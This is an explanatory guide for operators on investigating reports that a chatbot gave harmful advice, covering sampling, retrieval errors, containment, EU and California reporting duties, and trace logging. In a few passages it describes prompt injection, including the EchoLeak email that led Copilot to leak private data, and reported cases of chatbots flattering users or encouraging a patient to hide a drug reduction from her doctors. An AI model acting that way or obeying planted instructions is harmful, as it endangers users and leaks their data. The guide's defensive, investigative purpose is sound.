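# Investigating a report that a chatbot gave harmful advice: reproduction, diagnosis and regression testing

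## The parts of a chatbot and what a report of harmful advice can mean

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a statistical model trained on a large body of text to continue a passage. Clinics, banks and shops offer chatbots to the public, and people ask them what to do about a rash, a debt or a missed tablet. Some of the answers could hurt someone who follows them. When a user reports such an answer, the operator (the organisation that runs the chatbot) has to find out what the chatbot wrote, which parts of the system led to it, and what change will prevent it from happening again.

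In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) identified 15,555 health conversations among 202,590 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A second language model scored the answers for safety and rated roughly one conversation in five as high-risk. The scores measure only risk, since the researchers observed no health outcomes, and the users were paid crowdworkers, who are not a fair sample of any country. Even at a fraction of the one-in-five rate, a busy health chatbot would give some risky answers every day.

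The unit of an investigation is the session, which is one user's conversation with the chatbot and everything the system did to produce each answer. The trace is the stored record of those steps. It lets the team try the same inputs in staging, a copy of the live system where tests don't reach users. After a repair, the team adds the case to its evaluation suite, the test cases it runs before and after changes. People outside the operator usually have none of these. Digital Trends' *Getting health advice from AI chatbots comes with a problem* describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride from his diet, replaced table salt with sodium bromide on its advice, and was hospitalized with hallucinations and paranoia. His doctors could not see the conversation, so they had almost no way to work out what had gone wrong.

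### The path of one message

When a user sends a question, software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, combines it with other text to form the context. The context is all the text that the model receives when it writes an answer.

The system prompt comes before the conversation and contains the operator's standing instructions on tone, subject matter and what to refuse. Because the same text precedes every conversation, one bad line can make many answers worse. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after a change to its system prompt. A system prompt can also fail by leaving something out, such as who the users are.

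The next part is the conversation history, which contains the session's earlier messages and answers. The software sends it again at each turn, and if some of it is dropped, the model answers without that text. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an example from programming. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it at every later turn as well, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. In a medical conversation, the lost text might include the user's mention of an allergy.

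Some chatbots add a memory, which stores notes about the user from earlier sessions. These notes may be wrong or out of date, and even correct notes may not make the advice safer. In the high-risk conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had usually already mentioned the relevant fact, such as an ulcer, surgery or suicidal thoughts, and ChatGPT adapted its tone and content to the person without adding a warning. The researchers worked from exported conversations, however, and could not see the context the model had received. Where the user had disclosed the fact in an earlier conversation, they could not tell whether the memory had failed to supply it or the model had failed to use it, which a trace would show.

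Retrieval searches a document collection, such as a clinic's library of medicine leaflets, and places the passages it finds in the context. It seems to help overall. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested language models on cases that doctors had sent to specialists for advice, and the four clinical tools with retrieval had the lowest rates of potentially harmful error. But the collection may be out of date, or the search may return a passage that resembles the question but concerns something else. This second error is a particular risk with questions about missed doses. Albassam and Hughes (2020), in *What should patients do if they miss a dose?*, checked the documents for 1,501 prescription medicines on the British market and found no missed-dose instructions for 52% of them and specific instructions for only 9%. If a patient asks about a medicine that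 has no such instructions, a search that does not filter by medicine will probably return the instructions for a different one.

Tools let a chatbot look things up or act, for example through a web search or a booking system. Ezell and colleagues describe a support chatbot that normally checks a customer's order history but gives generic advice when a usage limit blocks the lookup. A tool can also return false information, or a page with planted instructions that the model then follows (prompt injection).

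The model generates an answer from the context, and that answer can reflect faults the model learned in training. For example, Ezell and colleagues note that users tend to reward agreeable answers over correct ones, so training on user feedback can teach a model to flatter.

Many operators use an input filter that checks the user's message and an output filter that checks the model's answer and may block it or attach a notice. Filters can miss a dangerous case or react to a harmless one. According to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios*, physicians who tested that product saw alerts for the American suicide and crisis line in some low-risk scenarios, but not in some where the user described a specific plan for self-harm. Most filters would also pass a sentence such as "take two tablets together", because it is correct for some medicines.

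All of this runs on serving hardware, where faults can occur however the instructions are worded. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that sent 0.8% of requests for one Claude model, and 16% in the worst hour, to servers configured for much longer inputs. A separate compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable next word from the model's options. Users complained of poor and garbled answers, not harmful advice, but faults like these could affect any answer.

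Harmful advice can start with the user's message. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports on a study in which about half of the mistakes appeared to come from users, who left out relevant symptoms or gave too little information. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, replied that it had since retired the model in the study. An operator cannot attribute such cases to user error alone, because it can instruct the chatbot to ask for missing information, as a nurse would.

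### Why one context can give a safe answer and a harmful one

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score z for every token it might write next, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to them. In the standard form of the conversion, token i has the probability

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

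where the sum runs over all candidate tokens and T is the temperature, a setting that the operator can often choose. Take two candidates whose scores differ by 2. At T = 1 the model draws the weaker candidate about 12% of the time, and at T = 0.5 about 2%. The token it draws then joins the context for the next step. If "skip" and "take" are the two candidates after "You should", a single draw can decide whether the rest of the answer is safe.

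How much this variation matters in practice depends on the model and the question. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each. For 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the outcome changed at least once between refusal, partial help and full help. The 20 runs covered four temperatures, whereas a deployed chatbot normally runs at one. With the temperature fixed at 1.0 and five draws per request, the outcome changed for 13 to 24%. Outcomes varied most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for requests about self-harm. All of these were plain requests for harmful material, whereas most people who receive bad medical advice have asked an innocent question. Larsen's results therefore establish that the variation exists, but they are a poor guide to its size in a large commercial health chatbot.

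A model can give different answers to the same context, mainly because of sampling, though hardware and changes to the system can contribute. One safe answer in staging therefore does not refute the user's report. A more useful measure is the failure rate, which is the share of answers that are harmful. To estimate it, the team replays the recorded context many times, giving it to the model again and generating a new answer each time.

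### Four kinds of harmful advice

A complaint that "the chatbot gave dangerous advice" can refer to a false statement, a true statement that is dangerous for that user, encouragement of a dangerous plan, or a missed warning. The team needs to know which, because it has to look in a different place for each.

False statements are the easiest to check. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) describes chatbots that claimed most pain medicines are safe during breastfeeding and that a baby can safely drink milk expressed from a herpes-infected breast. A reviewer with a good reference work can reject both claims without knowing who asked.

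Checking an answer against the reference work does not show whether a true statement endangers a particular user. Fasting carries little risk for most healthy adults but serious risk for someone with an ulcer. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), judges scored advice once without knowing the user's circumstances and once with a description of them. For highly vulnerable users, the score dropped from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). Those users were synthetic profiles, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella repeated the comparison on 5,657 real conversations, with a profile drawn from each user's earlier ones. About one in four of the conversations that had looked low-risk were rated high-risk once the profile was included. Ratings for fitness advice, which had looked among the safest, worsened most. A reviewer who sees only the reported answer would wrongly clear many such cases.

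Encouragement is harder to trace to any one sentence, because the plan may come from the user and each fact in the answer may be right. On 27 October 2026 the parents of a 31-year-old woman sued OpenAI over her death. International Business Times UK's *ChatGPT Told Dying Mum She Had 'Years' Left* summarises their claims that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing her prescribed anti-seizure drug and encouraged her to hide the change from her doctors. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, also reported the suit. If these allegations are accurate, an investigator would have to read how the plan developed over the whole conversation, because checking the schedule's arithmetic would miss the encouragement.

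Users can't quote a warning the chatbot never gave, so reports probably understate how often warnings are missed. Wu and colleagues found potential for severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. *IatroBench* (2026) scored harm from omissions and harm from wrong advice separately, and found more harm from omissions in all six models it tested. Both studies used prepared cases. The balance looks more even in real conversations. Of 128 high-risk conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted by hand, 56 lacked a needed referral to a professional and 61 contained incorrect or harmful advice, a category that includes guidance without safety warnings. A conversation could fall into both categories, as reported answers often will.

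### An invented example: the missed dose

In an invented example, a clinic runs a chatbot for its patients. At the end of a 14-turn conversation (a turn is one message and the reply to it), a user mentions having missed a dose of medicine A. The chatbot tells the user to take two doses together, which the leaflet for medicine A forbids. The chatbot's context contains a passage from the leaflet for a different drug, medicine B, that allows a double dose. The system prompt includes the line "Answer directly; do not send people to a pharmacist for routine questions."

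The medicines are fictitious, but real guidance differs between drugs in a similar way. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service, which advises British health professionals, says that, as a general rule, nobody should take a double dose to make up for a forgotten one unless a prescriber advises it. Yet the NHS's *I have missed one or more pill* tells women who have missed two or more combined contraceptive pills to take the last missed one now, even if that means taking two pills in one day. A blanket ban on mentioning double doses would therefore make the clinic's chatbot wrong about some medicines. For a missed combined pill, the NHS also recommends talking to a pharmacist or reading the leaflet in the pack, but the invented system prompt discourages talking to a pharmacist.

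The invented answer is a false statement about medicine A, although the passage it was based on is true of medicine B. It is also a missed warning, because it didn't suggest that the user check with anyone.

### Root cause and contributing causes

The invented example has at least three candidates for what engineers often call "the root cause" of a fault. The search supplied the wrong leaflet, the system prompt discouraged a referral, and the model failed to connect the name on the passage with the name in the question. An output filter that compared the two names could also have caught the answer.

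Ezell and colleagues borrow from the study of accidents in aviation and other industries, and treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes. System factors are choices in design and training, such as the line in the clinic's prompt. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as the passage about medicine B. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the system handled its inputs. They add that this last term does not imply a human-like mind.

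The causes may also depend on each other. The clinic's line about pharmacists might do no damage for months while the search returns the right leaflets, and the wrong leaflet might do none if the answer sent the user to a pharmacist. In Anthropic's Claude Code, an instruction to keep answers short combined with other prompt changes to lower the quality of its programming, although weeks of internal testing before release had shown no loss. Two unrelated changes had already lowered quality in March and early April. Because each of the three affected a different share of the traffic at different times, together they looked like one broad, uneven decline. Ezell and colleagues quote a similar account from OpenAI about an April 2025 update, in which changes that had each looked beneficial may together have made ChatGPT too flattering.

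A part of the system counts as a contributing cause if correcting it lowers the failure rate. This definition keeps the list of causes short, where a looser one could include everything, even the patient's forgetfulness. The clinic can test for contributing causes in staging by replacing the passage about medicine B and deleting the line about pharmacists, separately and then together, with enough replays of each version to distinguish a real drop in the failure rate from chance.

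## Receiving the report and limiting further harm

Finding the cause of a harmful answer can take days, and the chatbot may give other users the same advice in the meantime, so the operator has to act before knowing what went wrong. In the first hours, the operator checks whether anyone is in danger, judges how serious the advice is and how many people may have received it, and applies containment, a quick measure that limits harm during the investigation.

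### How reports arrive and what to ask

Many chatbots have a report button next to each answer. Users, relatives, doctors and staff also report answers by phone and email, and some people post screenshots on social media without contacting the operator. In the European Union, people can also complain to the AI Office, which enforces AI rules for the European Commission, about systems under its authority. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that complainants must identify themselves and that the Office may forward a complaint to a national authority. An operator could therefore first hear of a complaint from a regulator, long after the conversation.

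Users may also complain to the chatbot itself. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq gives the example of a bank customer who types "I dispute this transaction" and gets a polite reply, but the disputes department never sees the message. The same could happen to a patient who types "I did what you said and now I feel ill". The operator needs a rule that passes such messages to a person.

Staff should first ask whether anyone has followed the advice. In the invented example, if the patient has already taken two doses of medicine A, staff should connect the patient with a pharmacist, a poisons line or the emergency services before asking anything else. A person should handle this, because the chatbot might repeat its mistake.

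Staff then need enough information to find the session. A report button can attach the session's identifier automatically. Ezell and colleagues note that users who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which lets the company find the logs. If a report has no identifier, staff should ask for the date and time, the app or website, the account, and a screenshot if there is one. They should also ask about illnesses, other medicines and anything else that could make the advice more dangerous for this user. Staff should avoid asking the user to try the question again, because that could expose them to harmful advice a second time. Even a safe answer would prove little, since a new conversation has a different context.

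### The Tessa chatbot in 2023

The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, mishandled its first response to a report of harmful chatbot advice in May 2023. It had offered the chatbot, Tessa, on its website since February 2022. Researchers at Washington University, Stanford and elsewhere had designed Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, describe the original program as rule-based, so it could give only replies that people had written in advance. The company Cass ran it for the charity for free.

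Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa after hearing that the charity was closing its telephone helpline. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), she asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders, and it was soon advising her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories.

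When Maxwell described this on Instagram, Sarah Chase, the charity's vice president for communications, commented that it was "a flat out lie", the Daily Dot reported. Chase had earlier told Gizmodo that Tessa could not go off script. After Maxwell sent screenshots, Chase apologised briefly and deleted her comments. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, tried the chatbot and got similar advice. On 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots, the charity announced that it had taken Tessa down.

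The charity's chief executive, Liz Thompson, then told reporters that Tessa had come under attack. In HuffPost's *The National Eating Disorders Association Disabled Its Chatbot* (2023), she and Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, blamed "bad actors" who had tried to trick the chatbot, and Rauws cited a 600% surge in traffic. The news about the helpline had just made Tessa famous, which could explain much of the surge. Some visitors may well have tried to trick the chatbot, but any visitor might ask Maxwell's opening question.

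Rauws himself gave a likelier explanation. He told Michigan Public that in 2022 Cass had given Tessa an "enhanced question and answer feature" as part of a systems upgrade. The feature used generative AI, so Tessa could write new replies. Rauws said that the charity's contract covered the change. Thompson said that Cass had never told the charity about it and that the charity would not have approved it. She had earlier told TheWrap that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming", and had quoted Rauws as still trying to work out how "a closed system" could have produced the advice. That remark is hard to reconcile with his later account, although it reached the public only through Thompson. Both sides kept to their positions in interviews with the *Wall Street Journal*, summarised in Futurism's *We were not consulted about that, and we did not authorize that*. Outsiders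 cannot tell what each side knew without seeing the contract and Cass's correspondence.

There had been earlier warnings. In October 2022 the charity forwarded screenshots from the head of another eating-disorder organisation, in which Tessa recommended "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. The wording was quickly removed. Rauws said it came from the prewritten script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead the design, denied that her team had written it. Rauws also said that the charity had reported an answer from the generative feature in early 2023, and that Cass had dealt with it right away. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, asking then how a chatbot with a fixed script could produce a sentence nobody had written would have exposed the upgrade months before Maxwell's conversation. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and operators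 keep a log of changes to the model and the software around it. An operator that relies on a vendor should also require the vendor to report such changes.

### Judging severity and spread

Support staff and engineers usually can't judge whether the advice was harmful. Maxwell said that Tessa's figures might sound benign to the general listener, but that the focus on weight loss feeds the illness in someone with an eating disorder. Someone who knows both the subject and the users should make the judgement, such as a pharmacist for a question about medicines or an eating-disorder specialist for Tessa. This expert needs to know the user's circumstances as well as the chatbot's answer. In the invented example, a pharmacist can settle the main point in minutes by reading the leaflet for medicine A.

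The expert should rate the worst outcome that could plausibly follow if a user acted on the advice, and separately record what happened. Ezell and colleagues quote the OECD's definitions of an AI incident, which has led to harm, and an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. If the patient in the invented example asked a neighbour and took only one dose, the chatbot's answer was a hazard. It still needs urgent containment because another patient may follow the advice without asking anyone.

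To estimate how widespread the problem is, the team searches its stored sessions for similar cases. A search for words such as "missed dose" is quick, but it will not find a message that says "forgot my tablet last night". A search by meaning can. It uses a model to convert each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists, and returns the messages closest to the reported question. If the traces record which passages the chatbot retrieved, the clinic can also look for sessions in which the passage and the question name different medicines. This would find wrong answers about alcohol or storage as well as missed doses. A pharmacist then reads the results, or has a language model sort them first and checks a sample of its decisions.

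The team should also read a random sample of the sessions that the searches did not return. Finding no harmful answers in a small sample is weak evidence that the other sessions contain none. If 1% of the unreturned sessions contained a harmful answer, a random sample of 300 would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300).

The share of harmful answers is more useful when calculated among sessions that raised the same subject than among all messages. In VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023), Thompson said that Tessa's "off messaging" made up 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, or roughly 25. Most of the 25,000 may have had nothing to do with food or weight. If only 250 had asked about dieting, 25 bad replies would mean that one in ten of those questions got harmful advice.

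A single report of advice that could kill or seriously injure someone justifies containment, even if the search finds no other case. For less dangerous advice, the operator can wait for the first search results. If the search finds other users who received dangerous advice, the operator should warn them. A clinic can phone its patients, but the operator of a public chatbot may only be able to email users or post a notice in the app.

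### Saving the evidence, then containing the harm

Every containment measure changes the system under investigation. Editing the system prompt may overwrite the old version, and a corrected leaflet may replace the one that led to the harmful answer. After a rollback, the faulty version may no longer be available to test. Before containment, the team should therefore save the session's trace, the system prompt, the filter settings, the exact model version and the document collection as they were when the chatbot gave the answer. Copying the text and settings takes minutes. If the document collection is too large to copy quickly, the team can block edits to it and stop any automatic deletion of logs, which is just as fast. The team should also note when containment began, so that nobody later mixes sessions from before and after.

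The main containment measures differ in how fast they work, how much they cover and what they disrupt. The times below are rough and depend on what the operator has prepared.

| Measure | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off a feature or the whole chatbot | Minutes, if a switch exists | Everyone who uses it | Users lose the safe answers too and may turn to a worse source |
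| Temporary instruction in the system prompt | Minutes to hours | Every new answer, though the model may not always obey | Can alter answers on other subjects |
| Output filter | Hours, including a test | Only answers that match its rule | Blocks correct answers that look similar and misses rewordings |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Minutes to about a day | Whatever changed since that version | Brings back older faults and does nothing about a fault that was already there |

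Operators can combine these measures. After the April 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI changed the system prompt first and then spent about a day rolling back the model.

In the invented example, a filter on double doses would also block some correct answers. Switching off retrieval might make matters worse, because the model would still answer questions about medicines but without any leaflet. The clinic would do better to switch off missed-dose answers and have the software show a fixed message with the pharmacist's phone number. A rollback would help only if a recent change had caused the fault, and the clinic does not yet know whether one did.

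Switching off the whole chatbot is the safest choice when the team cannot tell which subjects are affected, as with Tessa, but users may then have nowhere else to get help. The charity closed its helpline in the same week, and Monika Ostroff, who had sent the complaint in October 2022, asked what it was doing for the people who had relied on the helpline and the chatbot. An operator should have a phone number, a staffed inbox or a page of checked information ready in advance.

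### When the operator must tell a regulator

The reporting duties in the main AI laws in Europe and California cover deaths, serious injuries and large-scale dangers, rather than every harmful answer. They mostly apply to particular kinds of company.

According to DLA Piper's (2025) summary, the European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to someone's health, or certain other grave damage. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or within 10 days if someone has died. Providers must also inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, which is another reason to save a copy first.

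The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start of this duty. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left Article 73 in place but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Those rules apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the Article 73 duty probably has little practical effect. Even afterwards, the Act will generally cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. A chatbot that answers routine questions about leaflets may never count as high-risk. If it legally counts as a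 medical device, however, device law already imposes a separate duty to report serious incidents.

The Omnibus also changes where some reports go. A company that develops both the model and the chatbot will generally report serious incidents involving a high-risk system to the AI Office, which can order the company to keep data. Chatbots in regulated products are an exception.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", have a separate duty to report serious incidents, whether or not the chatbot is high-risk. The EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show compliance, allows 10 days for an initial report of a death and 15 days for one of serious harm to health. The duty began in August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A clinic that uses such a model does not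 owe these reports, but it should tell the developer if the model seems to be at fault. The boundaries are unclear even to large companies. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a filing that the Act may not have required.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models and sets a higher threshold for reporting. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers only events such as the theft of a model or the loss of control over one that causes injury or death, or harm from a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risks involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Wrong advice about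 one patient's tablets would not count as a critical safety incident, even if the patient died.

SB 243, also in force in California since January 2026, applies more directly to everyday conversations, but it covers only "companion" chatbots, which people use for social contact, and exempts bots used only for customer service. Operators must have a protocol for messages about suicide and self-harm that includes referring users to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report the number of these referrals each year. The law sets no deadline for reporting an individual harmful answer, but users injured by a violation can sue.

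### Responsibility for a chatbot's statements

An operator with no duty to report an incident may still be liable for the advice. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him that he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards, but the airline's policy required him to apply before travelling. Air Canada refused to give him the reduction. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

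According to the Mondaq analysis, the tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The airline also argued that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website, but this did not persuade the tribunal, because the customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. The clinic in the invented example could expect a similar response if it argued that the right leaflet for medicine A was on its website all along.

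The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind courts elsewhere. The case concerned money, and a claim over an injury would also have to show that the advice caused the harm. The Mondaq analysis adds that, depending on the circumstances, a wrong answer may oblige an organisation to investigate, preserve evidence, check whether other users were affected and remedy the harm.

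## Retrieving the session

After containment, the team needs the trace of the reported session, because every later test starts from what the model received and wrote. Whether a usable trace exists depends largely on choices the operator made before the complaint, such as what to record and how long to keep it.

### Matching a complaint to a session

The easiest way to match a report to its session is by identifier. Chatbot software can give one identifier to the conversation and another to each answer, and a report button can send both. The answer's identifier saves time in a long session because it shows which answer worried the user. An operator that buys its model from another company should also store that company's identifier for each request. The company can then look up the request in its logs, which may reveal a hardware fault that the operator cannot see.

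When a report comes without an identifier, staff search by account and time. Users misremember times, and many logs use Coordinated Universal Time, which is an hour behind British clocks in summer. An answer a patient received at 21:00 in July would appear in such a log at 20:00. It is safer to search several hours either side of the reported time and read the sessions found. If a user has no account or shares one with a relative, staff have to search for the wording of the messages.

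A screenshot can be enough to find the session if the operator stores the text of its conversations. Staff search for an unusual phrase, since a common one such as "take two doses together" may match many sessions. If the user's message is visible, searching for it often works better than searching for the chatbot's answer, because it may contain a typing error or an odd turn of phrase. Where the operator stores only statistics, staff can count the tokens in the pictured answer and look for one of that length at about the right time, which gives a shortlist at best. Some models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and the stored count may include it, making it higher than the count for the visible answer.

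Staff should then compare the screenshot with the stored answer word for word. Users crop screenshots, often cutting off the question, and anyone can alter the text of a web page before taking one. If staff can't find the session, that does not show that the user invented the answer, because the log may have expired or the operator may never have recorded the session.

### What the trace should contain

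An investigator can often make a good guess at the cause from a partial trace, but replaying the session requires giving the model exactly the same text under the same settings.

| Record | Use in diagnosis | Use in replay |
|---|---|---|
| Fully assembled context | Reveals anything the software added or dropped | Essential, exactly as the model received it |
| Exact model version | Shows whether the model had recently changed | Essential, since another version may answer differently |
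| Sampling settings, such as temperature | Seldom explain a fault alone | Essential, since they affect the failure rate |
| Retrieved passages, with document versions | Separate a bad search from a bad document | Already in the context, but needed to run the search again |
| Memory notes | Reveal wrong or outdated facts about the user | Already in the context, but needed to test the memory |
| Tool calls and results | Reveal failed lookups, false data and planted instructions | Stand in for live tools, whose results may have changed |
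| Filter decisions | Show whether a filter ran and what it decided | Needed only to test the filters |
| Experiment flags (settings that give some users a trial version of a feature) | Explain why only some users had the problem | Needed to rebuild the same configuration |

The fully assembled context is the most important of these, and a copy of the conversation can't replace it. The user's screen doesn't show the system prompt, the retrieved passages or the memory notes, and it may show text that the model no longer received. The bug that made Claude Code forgetful removed old reasoning from the context, and a transcript of the user's messages and Claude's replies would not have shown this. If a tester pastes such a transcript into a new conversation, the model may receive more than it did in the original session and give a better answer.

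Document versions are easy to overlook. If the clinic in the invented example corrects a leaflet and saves it under the same name, investigators working from an old trace that records only the name will find the corrected text. They could wrongly conclude that the chatbot had good information and ignored it. Storing the passage in the trace avoids this.

Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the inputs and outputs of every component separately, including filters and any second model that checks the main model's answers. Without those records, a team that sees a bad final answer cannot tell whether the main model wrote it that way or a later step removed a warning.

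### A trace of the invented example

In the invented example, the patient presses the report button, which sends the conversation and answer IDs. A shortened trace of the last answer, with invented values, might look like this.

| Step | Recorded values |
|---|---|
| Session | Conversation c-4417, turn 14, answer a-90213, 20:14:07 Universal Time |
| Configuration | System prompt version 12, no experiment flags |
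| Input filter | Ran, no action |
| Memory | No notes for this user |
| Retrieval | One passage: leaflet for medicine B, section on missed doses, version 5 |
| Context | System prompt, turns 1 to 13, the passage and the new message, stored in full |
| Model call | Exact model version, temperature 0.7, answer ended normally |
| Output filter | Ran, no action |
| Answer | Advice to take two doses of medicine A together |

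A pharmacist can see within a minute that the passage concerns the wrong medicine. The team also finds the line in version 12 of the system prompt that discourages sending people to a pharmacist. The trace rules out a misleading memory note and missing earlier turns as causes. It also shows that both filters were working, though neither stopped the answer.

The trace does not prove that the passage caused the bad advice, since the model might have recommended a double dose without the leaflet.

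### The OpenTelemetry conventions

An operator and its suppliers often use different names when they record the same model call, which makes their traces hard to combine. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for records of what software does, is developing standard names for the data in generative AI traces.

A trace in this format consists of spans, each recording one operation and how long it took. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* uses a programming assistant as an example. One span covers the assistant's whole run and contains a span for each model call and each tool use. A health chatbot's trace could have the same structure, with another span for the leaflet search.

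OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists fields for recording a model call, including identifiers for the conversation and the answer, the temperature and other sampling settings, and the reason the answer ended. Separate fields record the model that the operator requested and the model that answered. In the examples, the requested model is "gpt-4" and the model that answered is "gpt-4-0613". An operator that stores only the first name may not know which version to replay. Another field holds the seed, a number that some providers accept to influence random sampling. Reusing the seed makes the same answer more likely but does not guarantee it.

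Under the conventions, recording software should not capture instructions, messages or answers unless the operator asks for them, because the text is sensitive and often large. An operator that has never changed the defaults will therefore find the model's name, the token counts and the duration, but not the patient's question or the advice. The operator can turn on text capture and keep the text either in the trace or in a separate store, with a reference in the trace. OpenTelemetry recommends the separate store for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, partly because the operator can then restrict who opens it.

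Even with text capture on, a trace may lack information the investigation needs. Recording software may shorten long messages, which makes an exact replay impossible. The conventions specify at least an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document, so the operator should add the document's version. Developers whose own software manages the conversation history may have to add the conversation identifier themselves. The operator should also check that filter decisions and experiment flags are in the trace, and add its own fields for them if they aren't.

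Many operators keep only a share of their traces to save money. If the clinic kept one in ten at random, about nine in ten complaints would have no trace. The conventions partly address this, because software that uploads the text to a separate store should do so even if the operator discards the rest of the trace.

The conventions are unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, writes that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had published no official release there by 21 August. Recording software built on version 1.36 or earlier should keep using the old format by default, so two parts of one chatbot may name the same field differently. Support also varies by model. Greptime (2026), which sells a database for such records, describes the recording library for OpenAI's models as the most mature and says community libraries cover Anthropic's and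 others. An operator should therefore run a test conversation, retrieve its trace and try to replay it before a real complaint arrives.

### Which records bear on which causes

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework that can help a team decide what to keep. It links each type of record to the three kinds of factor they distinguish.

| Kind of factor | What it covers | Records that bear on it alone |
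|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, the system prompt, scaffolding | System prompts, logs of the scaffolding, system documents and change logs, the scaffolding's code |
| Contextual factors | The task the user set, tools, information from the user and elsewhere | User messages, outside information such as web pages, records of each tool's version, state and errors |
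| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act | None |

Investigators can also learn about all three from the model's written reasoning, its answers and actions, the times and identifiers in the log, the system's settings, and access to the system itself. Ezell and colleagues value the settings and system access mainly because they let investigators reconstruct the incident.

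The framework separates the records too sharply in that it does not link user messages or outside information to cognitive errors. In the invented example, an investigator can tell that the model overlooked a mismatch only by comparing the medicine in the question with the medicine in the passage. The framework is therefore more useful as a checklist of what to store than as a guide to what to ignore.

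Many current models write out reasoning steps before they answer, and these steps may contain a visible mistake, such as mistaking the passage about medicine B for one about medicine A. Ezell and colleagues warn that this text does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. The leaflet may have influenced the advice even if the reasoning never mentions it.

Ezell and colleagues tried the framework on one public case, a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw called EchoLeak, which involved data theft rather than harmful advice. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led the assistant to reveal private information. From public documents, the researchers could tell that Copilot's software had not blocked the email or the leak. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's request or had recognized them as malicious and followed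 them anyway. These two faults would probably need different repairs. To determine which one occurred, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

### How long the records last

A clinic that buys its model from a provider may have two sets of records, its own traces and the provider's logs. The provider may not keep its logs for long. In May 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Providers revise these terms, which often differ between consumer apps and business contracts, so an operator should check its own contract before it needs the logs.

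Ezell and colleagues also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic offered approved customers zero-retention agreements, under which the provider does not store the data unless the law requires it. Such an agreement can suit a clinic with strict confidentiality duties, and the clinic can still keep its own traces. But its copy will then be the only one, so the provider will have much less to examine if the clinic suspects a fault in the model or the hardware.

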